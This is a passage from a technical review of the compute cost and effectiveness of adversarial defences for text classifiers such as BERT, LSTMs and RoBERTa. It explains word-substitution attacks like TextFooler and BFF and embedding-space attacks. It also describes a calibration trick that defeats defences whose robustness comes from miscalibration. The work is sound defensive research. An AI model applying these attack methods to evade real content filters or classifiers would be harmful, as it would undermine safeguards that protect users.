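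### Attacks that go out of date

The stored texts exploit the weaknesses of the model as it was before training, and nobody will deploy that version. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, attribute part of the problem to how training changes word vectors. It updates the vectors of a word and its synonyms independently, so their relative positions keep changing, and the most harmful synonym to substitute can change too.

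In a baseline from *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked a normally trained LSTM on AG's News with PWWS, stored enough altered texts to match 10% of the training set, and retrained. The new model correctly classified 86% of test stories that PWWS had altered to fool the old model, but accuracy fell to 56% when PWWS searched again against the new model. That was still well above the undefended LSTM's 30%, but on IMDB the same method raised accuracy under PWWS only from 2.2% to 3.6%.

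Results for BERT vary just as much. Li and colleagues found that augmentation raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6% on AG's News and from 10.3% to 19.0% on IMDB. Under BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from a language model, accuracy on IMDB rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%. They also point out that the defender has to choose an attack to train on before knowing which one an attacker will use.

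### Stored attacks, random copies and fresh searches

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of stored and fresh attacks. They trained BERT on SST-2 and IMDB, and the larger RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every run lasted three epochs. They used TextFooler and their own attack, BFF, which picks a position, then a substitute, and can return to an earlier text when a series of substitutions stops helping. In training, each search could call the model up to 1,000 times.

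There were three ways of using altered texts:

- **Stored attacks:** one search per training text against a fixed model, followed by retraining.
- **Random copies:** between 1 and 12 altered versions of each text, made by swapping in synonyms at random, with no calls to the model at all.
- **Fresh attacks:** a search against the current model at every training step, so that half of each batch consists of original texts and half of attacked ones.

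A text counted as correct under attack only if both BFF and TextFooler failed to change the answer within 2,000 calls each. The limits on substitutions were stricter than in most studies, with at most a tenth of the words changed, which is why undefended BERT still had 41.2% accuracy on IMDB under attack. Graduate students who labelled the altered reviews were right 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the originals.

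| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, training time | BoolQ, under attack | BoolQ, training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.2% | ×1 | 50.0% | ×1 |
| 4 random copies | 57.0% | ×4.5 | 58.4% | ×5.1 |
| 8 random copies | 60.9% | ×8.0 | 61.3% | ×9.3 |
| 12 random copies | 60.1% | ×11.5 | 63.0% | ×13.2 |
| Stored TextFooler attacks | 49.0% | ×56.1 | 61.5% | ×8.6 |
| Stored BFF attacks | 54.3% | ×60.0 | 62.3% | ×63.2 |
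| Fresh TextFooler attacks | 67.4% | ×58.0 | 65.3% | ×28.1 |
| Fresh BFF attacks | 78.9% | ×270.7 | 68.7% | ×215.9 |

On IMDB, four random copies beat the stored attacks with less than a tenth of the training time. None of these methods reduced accuracy on unaltered texts. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of storing searched attacks is misguided. The IMDB results support this, but the BoolQ results are less clear. Stored TextFooler attacks did as well on BoolQ as eight random copies and took slightly less training time, so random copies have a large advantage there only over BFF.

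Storing attacks also saved about as much time as the formula predicts. Fresh BFF attacks took 3.4 times as long as stored ones on BoolQ and 4.5 times as long on IMDB, against a prediction of about three. Longer searches against a hardened model would explain the excess. The exception is TextFooler on IMDB, where storing saved little time (×56 for stored attacks and ×58 for fresh ones). The stored figure looks too high, and it comes from a single run.

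The γQ/3 rule can also be checked against another method, because that method always used its full allowance. It tried 1,000 random versions of every text at every step and trained on the most harmful. The rule predicts a cost multiple of 335, and the measured values were 249 on IMDB and 280 on BoolQ. The prediction is too high, probably because a forward pass takes less time in a search than in training, but it is close enough for planning.

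For a developer with a fixed compute budget, the most useful comparison is between fresh TextFooler attacks and stored BFF attacks. On IMDB they took about the same compute, and the fresh attacks gave 13 points more. On BoolQ the fresh attacks took less than half as much compute and gave 3 points more. Repeating a weaker search against the current model was a better use of compute than running a stronger one once. Switching from fresh TextFooler to fresh BFF attacks added another 11.5 points on IMDB but took more than four times the compute.

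Training on stored attacks also gave uneven protection. Stored TextFooler attacks raised BERT's IMDB accuracy under TextFooler from 70.2% to 77.5%, but lowered it under random substitution from 73.1% to 67.7%. When BERT was trained on BFF attacks generated during training, its accuracy was at least 79% under each of four attacks, including a genetic attack not used in training.

These choices made little difference on SST-2, where sentences had only about 28 permitted versions on average and undefended BERT already kept 80.5% accuracy under attack. Training with a single random copy raised this to 83.5% and took 1.9 times as long, while training with fresh BFF attacks raised it to 85.3% and took 21 times as long.

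A developer can also avoid training on extra copies. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, replace each training text with a newly randomised version in every epoch, so the training set stays the same size and no search for attacks is needed. Their LSTM kept 82.2% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS, compared with 26.3% after ordinary training and 29.3% after training with stored PWWS attacks. But their method also swaps words at random in every incoming query, which disturbs the scores that PWWS relies on, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from training.

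### Generation time and training time

Published cost multiples usually combine the search for attacks with the training that follows. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, timed the two separately for BERT on MR, a set of short film reviews. They trained for seven epochs on 8,500 reviews and 850 altered ones that TextFooler produced at the start.

Adding the altered reviews to the training set makes each epoch 10% longer. Pairing every ordinary batch with a batch of altered reviews roughly doubles the work, however few altered reviews there are, because the program reuses them. SemRoDe uses paired batches and adds a penalty when the model's internal features for the altered batch differ from those for the ordinary one.

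The table gives times in the paper's units of GPU time, presumably seconds. The fourth column is the total time for generating attacks and training, divided by the time for ordinary training.

| Method | Generation | Training | Total multiple | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 365 | 1 | 13.8% |
| Stored attacks, added to the set | 494 | 396 | 2.4 | 11.8% |
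| Stored attacks, paired batches | 473 | 691 | 3.2 | 18.4% |
| SemRoDe | 537 | 694 | 3.4 | 39.0% |
| A2T | 2,655 | 670 | 9.1 | 13.8% |

Simple augmentation lengthened training by 31 units, or 8.5%, but generating the attacks took another 494. The training column therefore leaves out 94% of the extra time. The augmentation produced no detectable gain in this case, since accuracies of 11.8% and 13.8% are too close to tell apart on 500 test reviews. With RoBERTa, the same augmentation raised accuracy from 12.0% to 21.4%.

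SemRoDe's penalty required almost no extra computation beyond processing paired batches, and it more than doubled the accuracy under attack. It also helped against other attacks, raising BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 21.2% to 37.8%. Some of this improvement may depend on the attacker's search method. Formento and colleagues report a significant drop in accuracy when they replaced the greedy search used in training with other searches, such as particle swarm.

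They also read their timings as evidence that TextFooler generates attacks more efficiently than A2T, the reverse of what Yoo and Qi measured on IMDB. But the two rows aren't directly comparable, because A2T aims for twice as many altered texts as the TextFooler runs and, in its original form, repeats the search during training. A2T may well have been faster per attack but made many more attacks.

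Formento and colleagues found that generating new attacks in every epoch brought no significant improvement for BERT on MR, whereas the gap between stored and fresh BFF attacks on IMDB was 25 points. Text length is the most likely explanation for the difference. MR reviews are short, and on SST-2, another set of short texts, the gap was only 0.7 points. A short text has few harmful versions, so one search finds a good share of them. A long review has many more, so training against one can leave the model vulnerable to many others.

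### Does a bigger store help?

If one stored attack per text covers too little, a developer could store several. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tried this on SST-2 in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. They added one to four altered versions of every sentence, making training sets two to five times the original size, and trained BERT separately on each set.

The measure was the relative fall in accuracy under attack, averaged over TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, which alters characters as well as words. For undefended BERT the fall was 81.7%. Adding adversarial examples to the training set reduced the fall, but the gains levelled off at four to five times the original size. No enlarged set reduced it as much as PURE, the paper's own defence, which changes the model's internal representation and uses no adversarial examples. With PURE the fall was 58.4%, equivalent to an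 average accuracy under attack of about 38%, up from 17%.

The paper doesn't report how much compute it takes to enlarge the set, but we can estimate it roughly. TextFooler needed 87 calls per sentence against undefended BERT, and training lasted four epochs. If TextFooler supplied the attacks, each further copy of the dataset would take as much compute as 87/12, or about 7, ordinary training runs to generate, and one more to train on. The fivefold set would then take well over 30 times as much compute as ordinary training, and the last of its four added copies would have contributed almost nothing.

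### Synonym tables and substitution sets

Every method so far needs a list of permitted substitutes, and for some defences building these lists is the main preparation. The basic table of substitutes takes very little computing. Comparing every word in the 65,713-word counter-fitted vocabulary with every other, at 300 numbers per vector, takes about 2.6 trillion operations, a tenth of what one 600-call attack on a 200-word review takes.

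*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) defines two sets for each word. The synonym set contains every word an attacker may substitute for it, defined as words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its own. The perturbation set contains the words that SAFER itself swaps in at random. To build it, SAFER links all pairs of synonyms into a network, collects every word connected to the original by a chain of links, and keeps the 100 most similar to the original. The perturbation sets have to be this wide because SAFER's guarantee depends on overlap between them. If an attacker replaces "many" with "several", the random substitutes for the two words should be largely the same.

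Choosing the size of the sets takes more computation than building them. SAFER also trains its classifier on randomly altered texts, so each size requires another training run. Ye and colleagues tried five sizes on IMDB with a small convolutional network. They measured certified accuracy, the share of reviews for which a statistical test guarantees that no permitted substitution changes a correct answer. Certified accuracy was 65.6% with 20 words per set, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. With 1,000 words, the random swaps lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 67.5%.

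DNE, the defence of Zhou and colleagues, starts from the eight nearest neighbours of each word. In training it adds the neighbours of those neighbours, up to 72 substitutes in total, and represents each word by a random blend of the vectors in its set. The lists stay valid as the vectors change because they contain words rather than vectors. Every word in a blend also receives part of the update, so the vectors of similar words move together. This addresses the drift that makes stored attacks go out of date.

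Synonym encoding, or SEM, uses its table to remove the differences between synonyms. The program goes through the dictionary once, from the most frequent word to the rarest. A word without a code takes the code of its closest neighbour that has one, or becomes its own code if no neighbour does. Any neighbours still without a code then get the same one. If "film" comes first and "movie" is among its neighbours, both become "film" before the classifier reads the text. Training then proceeds as usual, and on Yahoo! Answers it converged faster because the encoded texts contain fewer distinct words.

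BERT with SEM kept 89.3% accuracy on IMDB under each of three attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.5%, down from 92.3%. SEM achieved this with little preparation, but the test favoured it. Wang and colleagues built the synonym sets for attacks and defences from the same counter-fitted vectors, so SEM had already merged most of the words that the attacks tried to swap.

Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler fell from 46.6% to 31.8% when its synonyms came from a different source than the attacker's, and DNE's fell from 44.9% to 28.7%. Such mismatches are normal, since Formento and colleagues found that the substitutes four common sources offer for the same word have an average overlap of between 1.6% and 10.4%. A larger synonym table wouldn't necessarily help, as SAFER's results with 1,000 words per set show.

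Synonym lists take a lot of computation to build when they depend on context. "Similar" can replace "like" in some sentences but not in others, so Ivgi and Berant checked every candidate in its sentence, using a part-of-speech tagger, the language model GPT-2 and a sentence encoder. They stored the results before training so that these models didn't have to run during it. An average IMDB review had 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, which required at least 350 checks. GPT-2 read about 100 words for each check. If they used the smallest GPT-2, which is about the size of BERT, this comes to roughly 16 times the computation of an ordinary three-epoch training run. The multiples of 4.5 to 11.5 for random copies measure training time and apparently exclude these checks.

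### Which costs come back?

Preparation is a one-off cost only as long as nothing it depends on changes. A deployed filter gets new training texts, meets new words and eventually moves to a new model, and each kind of stored work reacts differently:

| Stored work | New training texts | New words or synonym source | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour table; SAFER's and DNE's sets | Keep | Rebuild, then retrain | Keep |
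| SEM's codes | Keep, unless word frequencies shift | Rebuild, then retrain | Keep |
| Synonyms checked in context | Check the new texts | Check again | Keep |
| Random copies | Copy the new texts | Make again | Keep |
| Stored attacks | Attack the new texts | Search again | Search again, or accept outdated attacks |

With SEM, the developer must always retrain the classifier when the codes change, because the old classifier was trained on the old ones. For the other lists, nearly all the compute goes into the retraining that follows a rebuild.

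Stored attacks are the only item in the table that depends on the classifier. A team that retrains every month can reuse its synonym tables for years, but each month it must either run another full search or use attacks aimed at an older model. In the formula for C(N), that search therefore belongs with T, even though it finishes before training begins.

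## What does robust training cost when no words are searched?

In Ivgi and Berant's tests, searching for new attacks at every training step gave the best protection but made training take up to 271 times as long. Other methods skip the search and instead shift the vectors that represent words, compute limits on the effect of any permitted substitution, or change the loss to alter how the classifier learns from the original texts.

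### Attacking the vectors

BERT turns every token into a vector of 768 numbers. An embedding-space attack adds a small perturbation, δ, to all the vectors of a text, choosing it to raise the loss. PGD, short for projected gradient descent, builds up δ in K steps. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write one step as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

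Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. Dividing g by its length gives a direction, and α sets how far to move. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a step of α = 0.03 moves the vector by (0.018, 0.024). The projection Π shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than that.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. After the last step, the program runs another forward and backward pass on the shifted vectors and updates the model's parameters.

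FreeLB avoids that last pass. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the word vectors can also produce the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD doesn't use the parameter gradients during the attack, but FreeLB averages them over K steps and then updates the parameters once. The name stands for "Free Large-Batch", because averaging over K shifted versions of each text resembles training on a batch K times as large. The method is "free" only relative to PGD, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it still adds significant overhead to ordinary training.

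An earlier method for images, FreeAT, updates the parameters after every step. This makes more use of each pass, but each perturbation then targets parameters that have just changed. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed during the K steps. If dropout is used, which switches off random parts of the network during training, FreeLB switches off the same parts in every step so all K steps attack the same network.

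TAVAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training) works similarly but controls the perturbation token by token, whereas FreeLB limits only the total size of the perturbation across the text.

### Counting the passes

The cost multiple should follow from the number of passes. If every pass costs the same, PGD takes K + 1 times as long as ordinary training and FreeLB takes K times as long. PGD can be somewhat faster if the program skips the parameter gradients during the attack. An attack step then takes 4n operations per token for a layer with n parameters, instead of 6n, and the multiple is

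$$\frac{4K+6}{6}$$

With five steps, this gives 4.3 instead of 6. Wang and Lin used five steps for all three methods when they timed RoBERTa on SST-2, MRPC (judging whether two sentences are paraphrases) and SIQA (multiple-choice questions about social situations).

| Method | Predicted multiple | SST-2 | MRPC | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.3 to 6 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| FreeLB | 5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
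| TAVAT | 5 to 6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The prediction works for PGD on SST-2 and SIQA. It fails on MRPC, where PGD took far longer than six passes should, and for FreeLB it is about double the measured value.

Work done once per batch, such as loading texts and updating parameters, could explain FreeLB's low multiple but not the gap between FreeLB and PGD. If this work took 60% of ordinary training time, FreeLB's multiple would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, which matches the SST-2 figure. PGD's would be at most 3.0, but the measured multiple was 6.3. PGD took between 1.9 and 3.3 times as long as FreeLB, and the difference in passes can account for a ratio of at most 1.2. The two programs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in how efficient their code was or how many steps they actually ran. FreeLB's timings fit two or three steps better than five.

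Pass counts are therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to distinguish these methods from a word search. By the γQ/3 rule, the search alone takes 67 times as much compute as ordinary training if every text is attacked, at 200 calls each.

### A perturbation that may not reach the next word

The protection is often small. PGD raised BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7%, but FreeLB lowered RoBERTa's from 7.8% to 6.4%. Results on other data were better. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, TAVAT raised BERT's accuracy from 44.5% to 52.2%.

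Zhu and colleagues argue that an attack on vectors is strictly stronger than an attack on words, because it can make changes that no real word would produce. This holds only if the perturbation can also reach the real words. In Wang and Lin's settings, the perturbation starts with a length of up to 0.05 and grows by at most 0.03 in each of five steps, so it can't exceed 0.2 for the whole text and never reaches the formal limit of 1. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, report an average distance of 1.48 between two of BERT's word vectors before fine-tuning. Synonyms are usually closer together than that, but TextFooler often replaces several words at once. Training on perturbations of up to 0.2 may therefore never expose the model to changes as large as those in a real attack.

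Experiments by Li and colleagues support this explanation. They trained BERT on AG's News with different values of ε. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2% with PGD, and from 30.5% to 45.8% with FreeLB. Accuracy on unaltered stories changed by half a point or less.

With no limit on the perturbation's length, the number of steps determines how far it can go. Li and colleagues call this version FreeLB++. Its accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps on AG's News and then fell, probably because the shifted vectors no longer resembled the original text. Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ reached 51.5%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary FreeLB. On IMDB, with 10 steps, it reached 45.3%, compared with 29.4%. Under BERT-Attack on AG's News, however, FreeLB++ was two points worse than FreeLB.

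The extra steps make training slower, but the benchmark doesn't report by how much. Judging by the number of passes, FreeLB++ would take 10 times as long as ordinary training on IMDB and 30 times as long on AG's News. With that many passes, it's no longer clearly faster than a capped word search.

ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) aims the perturbation at real words. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of its synonyms:

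$$\hat{v}(w) = \sum_i a_i\, v(s_i), \qquad a_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

The possible averages form the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Its corners are synonyms, and putting all the weight on one synonym gives a real substitution. ASCC uses gradients to find the weights that raise the loss most, adjusting all the words in a text at once. This lets it reach distant synonyms in a few steps, although most points in the region don't correspond to any word.

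ASCC's drawback is that it needs a synonym list. Li and colleagues found that its accuracy on AG's News under TextFooler was 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% with another. With the other list, ASCC did worse than FreeLB, which needs no list, and ASCC's accuracy on unaltered stories was 92.3%, down from 94.5% without a defence.

### Bounds that cover every substitution

Any attack can miss a harmful substitution, but interval bound propagation covers every permitted one by calculation. For each word, the program records the lowest and highest value in each position across the vectors of all permitted substitutes. It then calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds for each number in the network.

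A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b needs two calculations. If the box has centre μ and half-width r, the new box has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. At the output, the program compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct label still wins, no permitted substitution can change the answer. Training minimises the loss for the worst scores inside the bounds.

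Training that tracks two numbers where ordinary training tracks one should take about twice as long, or three times as long if the program also computes the ordinary loss. Once the program has computed the boxes, the number of synonyms and the number of possible texts hardly affect the training time.

The bounds are valid but often much too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and a network subtracts x from itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues left BERT out of their tests of this method because existing techniques couldn't produce tight enough bounds for it.

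### Pulling synonyms together

Synonym encoding (SEM) merges synonyms before a text reaches the classifier, and it gives each word only one code. "Substantial" has several meanings, so once SEM groups it with the synonyms for one meaning, its code doesn't connect it to the synonyms for the others.

FTML (Fast Triplet Metric Learning), the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, moves word vectors during training instead of merging words beforehand. For each word w in a text, it takes up to eight synonyms, S(w), and eight random words, N, and adds this term to the loss:

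$$\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w'\in S(w)} d(w,w')\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\tilde{w}\in N}\min\big(d(w,\tilde{w}),\,m\big)\;+\;m$$

Here d is the distance between two vectors. The first part falls as synonyms move closer together, and the second lowers the term as random words move further away, up to a margin m. For BERT, m is 0.7 times the initial average distance, or about 1.04. If a word's synonyms are 0.8 away on average and the random words 1.0, the term is 0.8 − 1.0 + 1.04 = 0.84. It reaches zero when the synonyms coincide with the word and all the random words are at least 1.04 away.

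The random words are necessary because words with several meanings would otherwise pull unrelated groups together. Accuracy on unaltered texts was lowest when Yang and colleagues set the margin to zero.

FTML should add only a tiny fraction to the number of operations needed to train BERT. Computing sixteen distances between vectors of 768 numbers takes about 37,000 operations, while a training step takes about 660 million per token.

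BERT also needs a larger vocabulary for FTML, which requires one vector per word, because BERT splits rare words into pieces. Yang and colleagues added whichever of the 50,000 most frequent words were missing, which almost doubled the vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734. This adds about 22 million parameters, a fifth of BERT's size. Covering fewer words saves memory but makes the model much less robust. When they covered only 30,000 words, accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack fell from 81.2% to 64.7%.

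### Minutes per epoch in 2022

Yang and colleagues timed these methods on Yahoo! Answers, which has 1.4 million training texts in ten categories. The first three columns of figures show minutes per epoch for a small convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and BERT, and the last two show the LSTM's accuracy.

| Defence | CNN | LSTM | BERT | LSTM, unaltered texts | LSTM, under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
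| None | 9 | 13 | 371 | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| Interval bounds | 26 | 953 | not run | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Training on FGPM attacks | 444 | 573 | not run | 73.6% | 61.7% |
| ASCC | 55 | 125 | 2,523 | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| SEM | 9 | 16 | 371 | 72.3% | 57.0% |
| FTML | 22 | 29 | 384 | 71.4% | 67.8% |

These timings are old and would be different on current hardware, so the ratios between them are more useful. Over the five epochs that Yang and colleagues used, BERT would take about 31 hours to train without a defence, 32 hours with FTML and almost nine days with ASCC.

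Training with interval bounds took 2.9 times as long as ordinary training on the CNN, close to the predicted three, but 73 times as long on the LSTM. An LSTM multiplies some of its internal values together, and finding the range of a product takes more work than finding the range of a sum. It also processes words one after another, and the interval version probably couldn't use the fast routines that software libraries provide for ordinary LSTMs.

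Training on FGPM attacks, which use gradients to choose real words to substitute, took 49 times as long on the CNN and 44 times as long on the LSTM. The resulting models were more accurate on both altered and unaltered texts than those trained with interval bounds, but this method offers no guarantee.

FTML added 3.5% to BERT's training time, a small increase but much more than its operation count suggests. Looking up vectors in memory takes time that operation counts omit. The relative overhead is much larger on small networks, and FTML more than doubled the training time of the CNN and the LSTM. A developer may be able to run FTML only once and reuse the word vectors it produces. On IMDB, Yang and colleagues took word vectors that FTML had trained with a CNN, froze them, and trained an LSTM on top in the ordinary way. The LSTM reached 80.2% under PWWS, slightly more than the 79.0% it reached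 when trained directly with FTML.

The accuracies probably overstate how well the methods that use synonym lists work, because Yang and colleagues drew the synonyms for attack and defence from the same counter-fitted vectors. FTML moves the listed synonyms very close together. After training, "substantial" was only 0.0004 away from one group of its synonyms, so the classifier could hardly tell them apart. This gives no protection against a substitute missing from the list. The list also affects SEM's accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute SEM's lower accuracy in their tests to allowing up to eight synonyms per word, twice as many as SEM's original paper.

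### Softer labels and higher temperatures

Other defences change how confident the classifier becomes, without using an attack or a synonym list. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label towards 1. Label smoothing lowers this target and gives the remainder to the other labels. With two labels and a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. This adds almost no computation per text. Flooding-X, a related method, stops the loss from falling below a chosen level.

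Temperature scaling changes how the model turns its scores into probabilities. If label c has score l_c, its probability is

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

The temperature, T, is normally 1. At that temperature, if the scores of two labels differ by 3, the higher-scoring label gets a probability of 95%. At a temperature of 10, the same gap gives only 57%, and the model needs a gap of 30 to reach 95%. Training at a high temperature therefore pushes the scores further apart, which is meant to force an attacker to change a text more before the other label scores higher.

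Wang and Lin tested these methods alongside the embedding-space attacks. Training times are for RoBERTa, and both accuracies are under TextFooler on SST-2.

| Defence | Training time | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×1 | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| PGD | ×6.3 | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| FreeLB | ×2.6 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| TAVAT | ×4.2 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| Flooding-X | ×1.2 | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Label smoothing | ×1.1 | 12.3% | 11.6% |
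| Adversarial label smoothing | ×1.2 | 15.5% | 23.5% |
| Temperature scaling | ×1.1 | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Entropy-based temperature scaling | ×1.1 | 43.3% | 48.9% |

On these figures, there seems to be little reason to use the other defences instead of temperature scaling. It adds about 10% to training time, gains 35 points or more on both models, and barely changes accuracy on unaltered sentences.

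The times cover a single run. Wang and Lin tried five label-smoothing coefficients, so a developer who does the same needs five runs. They fixed the temperature at 10, which avoids extra runs to tune it.

The entropy-based version is their own. It sets the temperature to

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p)$$

where H(p), the entropy of the predicted probabilities, is high when the model is unsure. Wang and Lin credit this adjustment with the gain over a fixed temperature. But with two labels, entropy measured in natural logarithms can't exceed 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. It's hard to see how such a small change could matter much. The improvement on SST-2 is small enough to be chance, although the adjusted version also came out ahead in nearly all of their other tests.

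Temperature scaling had a much smaller advantage on SIQA, where undefended RoBERTa kept 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler. The entropy-based version reached 63.0% and TAVAT 62.3%.

### Is the model stronger, or is the attack lost?

TextFooler and similar attacks search for substitutions by measuring how much each change lowers the correct label's probability. After training at a high temperature, the model is deployed at a temperature of 1, where a gap of 30 between two scores puts the higher-scoring label's probability within about 10⁻¹³ of 1. Deleting a word may then cause no visible drop in probability, even if it brings the two scores much closer together. The attack may fail because the probabilities don't reveal which words matter, rather than because harmful substitutions are rarer.

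Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an undefended model in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, normally on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, then lowered its temperature to make it extremely confident. This can't make a model more robust, because dividing all the scores by the same number never changes which is highest. Yet accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. The attack now ranked words by importance very differently, with an average correlation of only 0.29 between the rankings before and after.

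They also devised an adaptive attack. The attacker collects the model's scores on a set of labelled texts and finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best match the correct labels, a step called calibration. The attacker then runs TextFooler on the rescaled scores and submits the resulting texts to the original model.

| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes | Standard TextFooler | TextFooler after calibration |
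|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Same model, confidence raised afterwards | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| Gradient normalisation only | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| Temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation | 56.6% | 26.8% |

Gradient normalisation rescales every update to the same length, so updates no longer shrink as the loss approaches zero. This is probably why the model becomes so confident. A developer who treats it as a technical detail could report a threefold gain in robustness that doesn't exist. Without gradient normalisation, calibration hardly changed the results for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC, so overconfidence doesn't explain them. PGD and FreeLB gained only about two points, and ASCC did slightly worse than no defence.

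High-temperature training appears to improve on the calibrated result for gradient normalisation alone by 38 points under the standard attack, but only 8 of those points remain after calibration.

This casts doubt on the 43.3% in Wang and Lin's table, because they ran TextFooler with its default settings and their main results include no calibrated attack. Film reviews allow a more direct comparison, since the dataset Wang and Lin call MR is Rotten Tomatoes. With BERT and a training temperature of 10, they report that accuracy rose from 3.9% to 35.3%. Raina and colleagues used the same model and temperature but calibrated the attack, and accuracy rose from 21.0% to 25.9%. The undefended models differ too much for a strict comparison, but gains of 31 and 5 points suggest that most of Wang and Lin's gain was illusory. The entropy-based version trains at nearly the same temperature, so the same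 doubt applies to it.

The remaining gain also doesn't appear on all data. On AG's News, raising DeBERTa's training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered its accuracy under a calibrated TextFooler attack from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues used only about a tenth of the training stories, the same change raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They don't know why. The best temperature also varied between datasets, from 10 to 200, so finding it takes several training runs.

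Label smoothing needs the same check, which Raina and colleagues didn't run. It makes a model less confident, and extreme underconfidence can also mislead an attack. On AG's News, raising a trained model's temperature, which flattens its probabilities, lifted accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%. Simple calibration may not undo this, so the attacker may have to run the attack many times at different temperatures and keep the temperature that works best.

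Calibration requires access to the scores, and a real attacker may see only rounded probabilities or a label. Extreme confidence could slow such an attacker down. When Raina and colleagues attacked an overconfident model with texts that had fooled a normal one, it still classified 52% of the TextFooler texts correctly. But some attacks use only the label, so confidence doesn't affect them. Yang and colleagues tested FTML against one of these, HLA. On Yahoo! Answers, it cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 10.0%, while BERT trained with FTML kept 70.0%. Misleading scores can't explain that gain, although the shared synonym list still might.

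## How much do test-time defences add to each query?

Training methods such as FreeLB don't slow down the deployed classifier. Test-time defences add anywhere from almost no time per query to more than twenty times what the classifier takes alone. Hoang and colleagues measured this range with BERT on the 25,000 reviews of the IMDB test set, cutting each review off at 256 tokens.

The table covers five defences. SAFER takes a vote over the model's answers to copies of the query with random synonyms swapped in, and RanMASK does the same with random words hidden. RSMI hides the words that affect the answer most and then takes a vote. TMD and AdvFooler change the vectors inside the model instead of making copies.

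| Defence | Time for the test set | Time per review | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 s | 3.0 ms | 92.1% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler | 77 s | 3.1 ms | 91.9% | 49.1% |
| TMD | 100 s | 4.0 ms | 92.1% | 45.1% |
| RSMI | 1,015 s | 41 ms | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| RanMASK | 1,752 s | 70 ms | 92.6% | 35.8% |
| SAFER | 1,772 s | 71 ms | 92.1% | 50.5% |

RSMI's time comes from a second run, in which AdvFooler took 87 seconds instead of 77. That 10-second difference is five times the 2 seconds that AdvFooler added to the undefended model's time, so AdvFooler's overhead is small, but the exact figure of 2.6% is unreliable. Hoang and colleagues do not report the hardware or the number of copies that SAFER and RanMASK classified, although the number of copies accounts for nearly all of the time those two defences take.

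A training method can slow queries too. ASCC, which trains on blends of synonyms, took 90 seconds in the same test, although the paper's text lists it among the methods with no overhead at query time.

### Voting over altered copies

SAFER and RanMASK both choose the label that most copies receive:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i)})=c\right]$$

Here x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th altered copy, f is the classifier, and the bracket equals 1 when the copy gets label c and 0 otherwise. If the classifier labels 11 of 16 copies of a review positive, the answer is "positive" with a score of 11/16. A harmful word can affect only the copies that still contain it after the random changes.

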